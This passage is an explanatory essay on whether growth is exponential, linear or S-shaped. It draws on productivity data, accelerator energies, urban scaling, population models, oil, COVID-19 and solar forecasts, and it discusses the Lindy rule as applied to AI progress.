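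American income doubled five times between 1820 and 2020, which is enough to rule out a single straight line. A line drawn between the incomes of those two years would be nearly three times too high in the middle. Yet total factor productivity, which economists regard as the main source of rising incomes, rises linearly in Philippon's data.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Income rises faster than productivity because a more productive economy also builds more machines and offices. In the standard growth model, if owners of capital receive a third of all income, five doublings of income require only about 3.3 doublings of productivity. Linear growth within each period can also approximate an exponential over two centuries if the yearly addition grows from one period to the next. Over any stretch in which productivity only doubles, linear and exponential paths differ by at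 most about 6%, which is hard to detect because economists can only estimate productivity indirectly.

The choice between exponential and linear growth matters more for forecasts than for describing the past. Suppose productivity is now growing by 1.5% a year. If that percentage stays constant, productivity will be 2.1 times today's level in 50 years and 4.4 times in a century. If productivity instead rises by the same amount each year, it will be 1.75 times today's level in 50 years and 2.5 times in a century. Forecasters can't tell from past incomes which to expect, because incomes over the last few decades would look much the same either way.

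### Why lists of exponentials mislead

People remember Moore's law because it lasted. A technology that improved rapidly for four years and then disappeared usually leaves no long series of prices to study. Farmer and Lafond chose their 66 technologies mainly because data were available, then dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement. This was reasonable because they wanted to forecast improving technologies, but a forecaster who took the remaining 53 as typical would conclude that technologies always get cheaper.

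Records can also end too early. Many of the chemical series in Farmer and Lafond's collection stop around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year, but prices may have kept falling for decades. Cutting records short makes exponential growth look briefer than it is. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from leaving out failures, which makes exponential growth look more common than it is.

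Nagy and colleagues also selected their data, keeping only measurements that beat every earlier one. This makes sense for tracking the best machine available, but a series of records can never fall. If progress stalls for ten years, the series has a gap where a yearly average would have a flat stretch.

Whether growth looks exponential can depend entirely on which quantity is measured. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms, reports a measure of performance that grew faster than exponentially for 800 years, but the energy of the arrow or bullet shows no exponential trend over ten centuries. The study derived the formula for its performance measure from the same historical data as the trend, which makes a regular curve easier to find. Inflation can also distort growth rates measured in money. Bornmann and colleagues calculate that British GDP grew by 14.45% a year from 1969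 to 1987, but most of that is inflation because they used prices of the time. For this reason, they warn readers to treat their economic comparisons with great care.

Choosing where a period begins and ends gives an analyst even more freedom. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell any story by selecting segments after the fact. They use a statistical procedure to choose the break instead. This prevents them from picking segments to suit a story, but a procedure designed to detect breaks still tends to find them. Bornmann and colleagues used such a procedure and found that physical and technical publications grew by 22.8% a year between 1793 and 1810, which they do not explain.

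One remedy is to start from a list compiled without regard to growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorted all US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated how fast each improves. ITIF (2020), a US technology policy think tank, notes that more than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, so each doubling takes more than five years. Fast exponentials like those in computing are therefore unusual. But Singh and colleagues inferred most of the rates from features of the patents, assuming that each technology improves at a constant percentage rate. Their estimates can show how fast technologies improve if they improve exponentially, but not how many do, or for how long.

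Zhang cites a 2021 study of algorithms in which Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found that nearly half had not improved at all, while 14% had improved faster than Moore's law. Because the study included algorithms that never improved, these percentages are closer to a base rate than anything in the collections of falling prices. But they don't measure how long any steady rate of improvement lasted.

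None of these studies gives a base rate for how long exponential growth lasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) searched 5,498 publications, selected 25 studies that extrapolate trends and sorted them by method, but it did not aim to estimate a base rate. To do that, researchers would have to choose a set of growing quantities before knowing how each turned out, and decide in advance how large a change in the percentage growth rate counts as an end. They would also have to treat trends that are still running as unfinished, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial closes. Without such a count, the claim that exponential growth is usually short is plausible for populations but unproven for technologies. The records for computing show that more than 20 doublings are possible, but not how often a trend that has doubled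 five times will double five more times.

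## How can growth continue after each part reaches its limit?

Computing power per dollar doubled 36 times between 1890 and 1999, as engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. Growth can outlast each technology if a better one is ready when improvement in the old one levels off. The envelope is the curve through the best performance available at each date, whichever technology provides it.

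### Three staggered S-curves

Suppose three technologies follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 units of performance. They reach their inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30, and each one's performance doubles every 18 months while it is far below its ceiling. The last two columns show what happens if the third technology comes ten years late.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Best available | Third, if late | Best available, if third is late |
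|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 1 | 91 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 909 | 909 | 91 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 990 | 500 | 500 |

If all three technologies arrive on time, the best performance rises tenfold between years 15 and 25 and tenfold again by year 35, doubling about every three years on average. The growth is uneven, because performance less than doubles in the five years before a replacement and rises more than fivefold in the five years after it. By year 40 growth has nearly stopped, because there is no fourth technology.

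If the third technology is late, the best performance rises by only 10% between years 25 and 35. Growth then resumes at the old rate but ten years behind, so performance stays at about a tenth of the old trend unless later technologies arrive early. Up to year 25, the best performance is the same whether the third technology is on time or late. Only the third technology's own performance differs, and in year 20 it is 9.9 if the technology is on time and 0.1 if it is late.

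The envelope is exponential here because the ceilings rise by a constant factor at equal intervals. If the ceilings were 10, 20 and 30, it would be roughly linear. If each ceiling were ten times the last and the intervals kept getting shorter, it could be hyperbolic. So staggered S-curves explain how growth can continue after each technology reaches its limit, but not why that growth should be exponential. Improvements can also multiply one another instead of competing, as in a model of AI progress in which capability is a product of S-curves.

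### Particle accelerators

The standard example is the Livingston curve, which plots the energy of the most powerful particle accelerators. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, reports that this energy rose about ten-billion-fold in the 60 years after 1930. That is 33 doublings, or one every 1.8 years. Each type of machine improved exponentially until it reached a limit, and then physicists introduced a new type.

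Accelerator designs reached their limits for different reasons. In a cyclotron, particles spiral outward through a magnetic field while an alternating voltage pushes them at every half-turn. Near the speed of light, they fall out of step with the voltage. Physicists solved this by varying the voltage's frequency, but higher energies still needed wider magnets, which became too expensive. The synchrotron strengthens its field as the particles speed up, keeping them on one narrow ring, so it needs magnets only along that ring. Colliders then sent two beams at each other, because a beam that hits a stationary target wastes most of its energy pushing the debris forward.

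The last step, colliding beams head-on, makes the Livingston curve steeper than the growth in beam energy. The curve rates a collider by the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions in a stationary target, which rises with the square of the collision energy. The first cyclotron reached 80,000 electronvolts in 1931, and the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, reached about 900 billion per beam in the late 1980s. Beam energy therefore doubled about 23 times, and head-on collisions account for the curve's other ten or so doublings.

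The envelope has since flattened. The Large Hadron Collider began colliding protons at 7 trillion electronvolts in 2010 and has run at 13.6 trillion since 2022. That is about two doublings in 16 years on the Livingston scale, compared with nine at the old rate. The current upgrade will mainly raise the number of collisions. CERN, which runs the collider, has proposed a 91-kilometre ring that would reach about 85 trillion electronvolts, but not before the 2070s.

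American physicists had planned to build the next machine much sooner. The Superconducting Super Collider, a ring in Texas, would have reached 40 trillion electronvolts around 2000, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after its estimated cost more than doubled. On the Livingston scale, it would have been about 500 times as powerful as the Tevatron, close to what the old trend required by 2003. The curve therefore flattened when it did because of money, well before physicists ran out of ways to build a stronger machine.

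Following the historian Derek de Solla Price, Ekers treats changes in how research is organised as another way past a ceiling. Research moved from individuals to institutes, then to national facilities and finally to international ones, and each step made more money available. Particle physics has already taken the last step. Price thought that a field at its ceiling would become chaotic, die out, or find a new technology or form of organisation and start growing again. Ekers concludes that every active field must still be growing exponentially because the others have died, though he calls this conclusion rather simplified. Particle physics is a counterexample, since it is still active even though its energy curve has flattened.

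The sensitivity of radio telescopes grew exponentially for longer. According to Ekers, it rose 100,000-fold after 1940, partly because astronomers replaced huge single dishes with arrays of smaller ones. He gives a doubling time of three years, but a 100,000-fold rise over that period implies about four.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended this pattern to technology as a whole, using Moore's law as his template, as Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*. In his account, each technology levels off, but its successors build on it, and the resulting "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projects it forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

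The main objection from history is that the next curve may not arrive on time. It has been late for the Livingston curve and for passenger aircraft. Jets roughly doubled the speed of airliners in the 1950s, and Concorde doubled it again in 1976, but airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and have not flown passengers faster than sound since. Technologies can also disappear. Ekers notes that the technology of the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator from about 80 BC, vanished for a millennium.

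As a technology nears its ceiling, further work on it yields less improvement, so companies and researchers have more reason to try alternatives. This is some reason to expect a successor, but it doesn't determine how long one will take. With chips, research effort had to grow 18-fold to keep progress steady. Kurzweil could reply that his law concerns technology in general, so a late successor in one field doesn't matter. But technology in general has no agreed unit, so whether it has grown exponentially depends on what one measures.

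A much older version of the law has failed. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Cities that need ever faster innovation

Kurzweil's law doesn't say how often successors must arrive. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, derived an answer for cities. Their team, which included Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities Y vary as a power of the population N:

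Y = Y₀N^β

The exponent β was 1.12 for total wages in US cities, 1.27 for new patents and 0.83 for road surface in German cities. A city twice as large as another therefore has about 2.2 times the wages and 2.4 times the patents, but only 1.8 times the road surface.

The model assumes that a city spends its resources on maintaining its residents and adding new ones. If R is the cost of maintaining one person per unit of time and E is the cost of adding one, then Y = RN + E(dN/dt), which gives

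dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

This is West's equation for animal growth, with β in place of 3/4. If β is below 1, the city stops growing at a certain size, as an animal does. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, resources per person rise with size while upkeep per person stays the same. Any city large enough to cover its upkeep then grows ever faster, and its population reaches infinity at a finite date. For a city of a million people, Bettencourt and colleagues put that date about 50 years away.

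Real resources run out before growth can become infinite, and the model then predicts stagnation and collapse. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But innovation only postpones the infinity, because the time available in each cycle is proportional to N^(1−β) and so shrinks as the city grows. If β is 1.1, each doubling of the population shortens that time by about 7%. If the population doubled in every cycle and the first cycle lasted 40 years, the city would need infinitely many innovations within about 600 years.

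Bettencourt and colleagues found some support for the model in the history of New York, which grew in shorter and shorter bursts separated by brief slowdowns. But New York had 7.9 million people in 1950 and only 8.8 million in 2020. The model can explain this if the necessary innovation did not occur, but then it is hard to refute unless someone measures innovation independently.

A more basic objection is that the exponents come from comparing many cities at one date, whereas the equation describes one city over time. Suppose a town of 100,000 people covers 50 square kilometres, a city of 10 million covers 2,000, and each expands in proportion to its population. Each has an exponent of 1 over time, but comparing them gives 0.8 because the larger city is denser. Marquis and Barthelemy found this pattern in real data (*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, 2026). Individual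 cities spread roughly in proportion to their populations, while comparisons across 19 cities gave exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Marquis and Barthelemy found that wages in 363 US metropolitan areas scale with city size with an exponent of 1.13 across cities, but an average exponent between 4 and 5 within each city over time. The higher figure doesn't measure the effect of city size either, since national progress also raises wages. But the discrepancy shows that an exponent from one kind of comparison can't simply replace one from the other. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from the built-up area of 275 Chinese cities. Marquis and Barthelemy accept comparisons between animals of different sizes, because those animals face similar constraints in transporting energy through their bodies.

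Researchers also disagree about whether β is above 1. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) found that most urban indicators rise in proportion to population, wherever one draws the city boundaries. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, showed mathematically that combining separate cities pushes the measured exponent towards 1, and that splitting a city can do the same. Badly drawn boundaries could therefore hide a real effect. The dispute matters because growth levels off if β is below 1 but reaches infinity if β is above 1, and the estimate for wages is only 1.12.

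### World population and the feedback that broke

The city model also assumes that a richer population turns its surplus into more people. This was broadly true of humanity for most of its history, and it is why von Foerster's hyperbola fitted past world population well. He and his colleagues reasoned that crowding slows growth in most species, but that people communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. Their fitted formula, with t as the calendar year, was

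N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the population in October 2026 at about 8.3 billion.

The formula stayed accurate for decades after the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s because its population estimates had started too low. The population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, while the formula gave roughly 1.5% to 1.7%. The formula's growth rate passed the real rate only in the mid-1970s, and its population total took another twenty years to catch up.

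In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model that explains why population growth might be hyperbolic. He assumed that better technology led to more people, not to higher incomes, and that each person had the same chance of inventing something. If the population doubles, there are twice as many inventors, so technology improves twice as fast and the population's percentage growth rate doubles. The speed of growth is then proportional to N², which is the general growth equation with p = 2. Kremer found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of the time since one million BC.

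The link from output to population broke first. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, dates the break to about 1880 in the richest economies, where people began to have fewer children as output rose. More people still produced more ideas, which still raised output, but the extra output now raised incomes instead of population. Income per person in those economies has since grown at a roughly constant rate. In much of the rest of the world, death rates fell before birth rates, so world population growth kept speeding up until the 1960s.

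Von Foerster calculated that the birth rate would have to halve for the population to stabilise, and he expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population, world output and share prices. The curves reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years, which they interpreted as the approximate date of a change of regime. They compared this to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster as it settles until friction stops it. In their data, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date. Because 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000 years they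 studied, they concluded that the change had already begun.

Johansen and Sornette also reject the city model's solution. They argue that innovation is part of the feedback that drives growth towards infinity, so more innovation of the same kind can't prevent the change of regime. This is right if innovation still produces more people, but it had already stopped doing so. Their interpretation is also hard to test, because both faster growth and a slowdown would fit it. Their predicted date is about 25 years later than von Foerster's, and the error ranges don't overlap.

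The same history also fits a series of exponentials. Johansen and Sornette cite the economist Robin Hanson, who described world production as the sum of three exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. In Hanson's account, growth sped up because new modes replaced old ones, and his formula never reaches infinity. But the record contains only two changes of mode, too few to predict when another might come.

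## Can a forecaster tell in advance when growth will slow?

Forecasters usually can't tell from the growth curve alone when growth will slow. They can estimate the growth rate from early data but learn almost nothing about the limit, and in the best-known cases they expected the slowdown too soon. They have done better when they knew something about the limit itself, such as the amount of oil in the ground.

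### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

In the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate of y is k(1 − y/L). It falls in a straight line as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling L, so a forecaster could plot the growth rate against y and extend the line to zero. But a small measurement error can greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 and k is 40% a year, the growth rate is 39.6% when y is 1 and 39.2% when y is 2. If the forecaster measures the second rate 0.4 percentage points too low, at 38.8%, the line reaches zero at about 50, half the true ceiling. If the forecaster measures it 0.4 points too high, at 39.6%, the line is flat and there seems to be no ceiling.

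Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if data can determine its value. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data are good enough to do so. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because three exact measurements fix the whole curve, but it isn't practically identifiable from a few noisy measurements near the bottom.

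If the forecaster doesn't know that the curve is logistic, even perfect early data may not be enough. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the equation for an S-curve as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

Here H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic equation, H is 1 − y/L, so damping begins at once. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a different form:

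H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential up to that point. H then falls in a straight line to 0. Sandberg and colleagues plot such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four are identical while y is below 0.25, so no one could tell them apart in that range, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. A crop behaves similarly if its yield doubles with each doubling of nitrogen until phosphorus runs short.

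Growth can also pass from one group of people to another. The first buyers of a new technology often differ from later buyers, so early sales may contain no information about later demand. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations made up of two groups, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

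A forecaster can fit a logistic curve to early data and read off a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty", because the ceiling comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A close fit to past data is weak evidence that the assumed shape is right. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated data from known growth curves and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

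### Estimating the ceiling when the curve is logistic

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. The true ceiling and growth rate were both 1, and the inflection point came at time 0. They took five measurements at times −5 to −1, while the curve rose from 0.7% to 27% of the ceiling. They added random noise to each measurement, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the first three true values. They then estimated the ceiling with Bayes' rule, initially treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and repeated the process 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

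Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it helps to know more about the process behind the data. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the two averages. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19, so a typical single estimate was no closer to the truth. The assumed range was also centred on the right answer, so a forecaster with no data would have estimated the correct ceiling of 1. In real cases, the plausible ceilings may differ by many orders of magnitude.

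Fitted S-curves also tend to have an inflection point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and kept refitting a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted one stayed near the date of the forecast and moved forward with it. An inflection point far in the past would not fit the data, since growth would already have flattened, but a chance dip in the latest figures can be enough to produce a fit with one just ahead. The fitted ceiling is then about twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating this figure as a lower bound on the real ceiling, unless there is reason to think damping is strong at the start and weaker later.

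Once growth has passed the inflection point, forecasters can estimate the ceiling well from the data. By then growth is already slowing, so the estimate comes too late to predict the slowdown.

### Oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970. Hubbert used estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, as well as the production curve. If the total was 150 billion barrels, he expected the US peak in about 1965, and if it was 200 billion, in about 1970. A third more oil delayed the predicted peak by only five years, as one would expect when production is growing exponentially.

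The record US oil production set in 1970 stood for nearly half a century. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and production passed that record in 2018. The estimate of recoverable oil had depended on the extraction methods of the time.

World oil production has continued to rise, although forecasters have repeatedly predicted that it would soon peak. Sandberg and colleagues find this striking because oil is certainly finite and the data are plentiful. A finite supply guarantees a peak, but a forecaster can't date it without also knowing how much oil future methods and prices will make worth extracting.

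### COVID-19

S-curves fitted the early Chinese outbreaks of COVID-19 well once those outbreaks were over. Forecasts made with similar curves were much less accurate. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections. The paper had not allowed for later waves, which a single S-curve can't represent.

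Growth that is visibly slowing may not be about to stop. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models Spain's first lockdown, with people moving in and out of confinement. If confinement is strong enough in this model, active cases peak and then fall. If it is slightly too weak, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again, with a longer doubling time, until the epidemic starts to run out of people to infect. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the slowdown alone which one is happening.

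Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 and obtained a 26% chance that the lockdown would make cases peak. Cases did peak, around 18 April. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since an event with a 26% chance isn't rare. Spain also tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which may have changed the outcome.

Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, using settings under which the lockdown fails. A fit to the growth phase of these data still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. With Spanish data from three weeks after the peak, the estimated end of the epidemic was still uncertain by about three months. They conclude that forecasters can give only probabilities for a turning point.

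Epidemic forecasts can also prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. If a government reacts to a frightening forecast by closing schools, cases may stay low and the forecast will look too pessimistic. Sandberg and colleagues count this as a success, but it makes it harder to judge the accuracy of past forecasts.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared its solar power scenarios with what happened. He said in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) that every edition since 2002 had assumed the solar sector would hardly grow or would even contract. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to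 match the latest figures, then projected roughly constant installations from there.

pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2018 *World Energy Outlook* had annual solar installations falling steadily until 2035. By 2025, annual installations were about six times as high as in 2018. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks these projections second in a list of premature S-curves, between United Nations birth-rate projections and a curve that a team at Wharton fitted to AI data. He attributes them to a "World Energy Organization", apparently misreading the initials of the *World Energy Outlook*.

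The IEA says the *Outlook* explores possible futures and doesn't forecast, according to pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018). That defence doesn't apply to its separate five-year forecasts for renewable energy, which were wrong in the same way. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* reports that the editions before 2016 showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, while actual growth kept rising.

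The errors were specific to renewables. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer report in pv magazine that the *Outlooks* from 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate on total energy demand but greatly underestimated solar power. Even a 2022 scenario for net-zero carbon emissions had annual solar installations peaking at 657 gigawatts (GW) in 2040. Installations already reached 593 GW in 2024.

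Solar growth is now slowing. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects new solar power to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026. This 14% drop would be the first in more than a decade. The main cause is a reform in China that has forced solar producers to sell their electricity on the open market at much lower prices. Some large markets are also approaching saturation, and operators there have to switch solar plants off for more hours to protect the grid.

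The IEA partly predicted this. In October 2025 it forecast slightly lower installations from 2026 to 2028 because of policy changes in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It was right about the timing and the main country but underestimated the size of the fall. An agency that keeps predicting a slowdown will eventually be right, so one success proves little, but this forecast deserves more credit than the earlier ones because it correctly named a specific cause. The research company BloombergNEF missed the fall for much longer. In August 2026 it still expected 649 GW for the year, and it now expects 556 GW.

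Solar power hasn't reached a ceiling. Total capacity will still grow by roughly a fifth in 2026, and the IEA and BloombergNEF both expect annual installations to rise again from 2027, though more slowly than before. For 2030, the IEA forecasts installations of 632 GW and BloombergNEF 658 GW. Lopez and colleagues had expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, which now looks optimistic. But the IEA may be repeating its old mistake of forecasting nearly flat annual installations. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3,600 GW in total from 2026 to 2031, which would keep annual installations at about the current level.

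### How much the record proves

These cases don't show how often early predictions of a slowdown are wrong. Sandberg and colleagues had no complete set of COVID-19 forecasts, and Alexander chose his examples because they were wrong. Examples of people extending a trend for too long are just as easy to find. Von Foerster's formula gave a 2020 population of 27 billion, and physicists who expected accelerator energies to keep doubling every two years would have been badly wrong by 2010.

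Both successful forecasts used information that the growth curve didn't contain. Hubbert had estimates of recoverable oil, and the IEA knew about changes in policy. Similar information sometimes exists for other systems. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and it halts before then if enough people become immune. Epidemiologists can estimate what fraction is enough from how contagious the disease is, assuming people mix at random.

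Under one rule of thumb, predictions from an S-curve become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues trust this rule only if the forecaster knows the ceiling from independent evidence. Otherwise, the forecaster has to use an estimate of the ceiling to judge whether that same estimate is reliable. The study that proposed the rule greatly underestimated the eventual number of COVID-19 cases.

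### A rule for forecasters who know only a trend's age

If a forecaster has no information about the limit, the trend's age may still help predict how long it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of a rule for this when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts that Gott assumed he had come at a random moment in the wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of it. If so, the wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

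The general rule follows from the same assumption. Let T be the trend's present age and t some further period. If the trend lasts exactly t longer, then it has now completed a fraction T/(T + t) of its life. If it lasts longer than that, the fraction completed is smaller. The trend therefore lasts at least t longer whenever the completed fraction is T/(T + t) or less. If every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is

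P(lasts at least t longer) = T/(T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The chance that the remaining life is at least twice the present age is one third. People call this pattern the Lindy effect.

The mean remaining life is infinite. If we count every remaining life longer than a cut-off M as exactly M, the average is T × ln(1 + M/T), which grows without limit as M rises. A few extremely long-lived trends dominate the average, so only the median and the probabilities are useful for forecasting.

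Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026. He dated the current period of progress from 2019, seven years earlier, so the chance that it would end within two more years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He wrote that such a trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, which is true of the median but not of the mean.

Alexander acknowledged that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks in the history of language models that could serve equally well. The table shows the results of applying the rule from several starting points, including some of these landmarks.

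| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 3% | 2090s |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| Chatbots, late 2022 | 3.5 years | 36% | late 2029 |
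| The first reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | early 2028 |

The right row depends on what has to stay the same for the trend to count as a single trend. Someone who thinks that training models to reason at length began a new trend should use 2024, while someone who sees it as one more improvement in a longer series should use an earlier date. The rule doesn't determine which date to use, and the choice changes the result by a factor of more than four even if we leave out the 1950s. The rule also applies to any change in the trend, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

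The result also depends on the unit. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) extends the same reasoning to quantities that accumulate over time, such as the sales of an album. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years. Applied to the time elapsed, the rule gives a median of seven more years, or seven more doublings at the same rate. Applied to the quantity itself, it gives a median ceiling of twice the present level, or only one more doubling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an S-curve is near the bottom or the top for most of its duration, so a random moment is unlikely to fall near halfway to the ceiling. They have regularly seen ceilings far above twice the current level.

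The forecast also depends on which version of the Lindy effect is used. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the effect, set the mean remaining life equal to the present age. Ord shows that the mean and median remaining life can't both equal the present age. In Mandelbrot's version, the chance that something of age T lasts at least t longer is the square of T/(T + t), which gives a seven-year-old trend a 40% chance of ending within two years. The writer Nassim Taleb has proposed a mechanism in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low. This replaces the square with a square root, and the trend's chance of ending within two years drops to 12%.

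### Objections to the rule

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's reasoning fails once the forecaster knows the age. In a large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves compiled a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

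Caves shows that the correct probability of something lasting a given time longer depends on how long things of its kind usually last. If S(x) is the share of them that last at least x, something that has already lasted T has a chance S(T + t)/S(T) of lasting at least t longer. This equals Gott's formula only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x. Caves accepts Gott's formula as the best available guess when a forecaster can identify no relevant time scale, but thinks this is rare, especially for human institutions.

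Gott tested his rule on 44 plays running in New York in 1993 and on 313 world leaders then in power. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within the 95% range he had predicted, and about 94% of the leaders fell within theirs. However, the range for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, so a play that had run for a year could close about ten days later or 39 years later. Ord proves that if one guesses every year of people's lives that they will live as long again as they already have, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low. Yet the guesses are far too low for children and far too high for the old. Such tests therefore can't show that the rule is accurate for a trend of known age.

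Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in Gott's argument but defend its central idea, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. Ord gives a reason this might be true of trends. If a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but the forecaster doesn't know that chance, each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is small. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for this situation, which gives a trend that has lasted n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of ending in the next one. For a seven-year-old trend, the same reasoning gives a 20% chance of ending within two years, close to Alexander's figure.

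Laplace's assumption may not suit exponential growth towards a fixed limit. If a forecaster knows that the limit lies within the next 20 doublings and considers each equally likely, there is a 5% chance that growth reaches it during the next doubling. After ten doublings without reaching it, the chance for the following one is 10%. The chance rises as growth continues, whereas under the Lindy rule it would fall. Laplace's assumption is more suitable if nobody can put an upper bound on the limit, or if new technologies keep replacing those that have reached theirs. Using the rule therefore requires some judgement about limits, although it is meant to help forecasters who know nothing about them.

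### Who bears the burden of proof?

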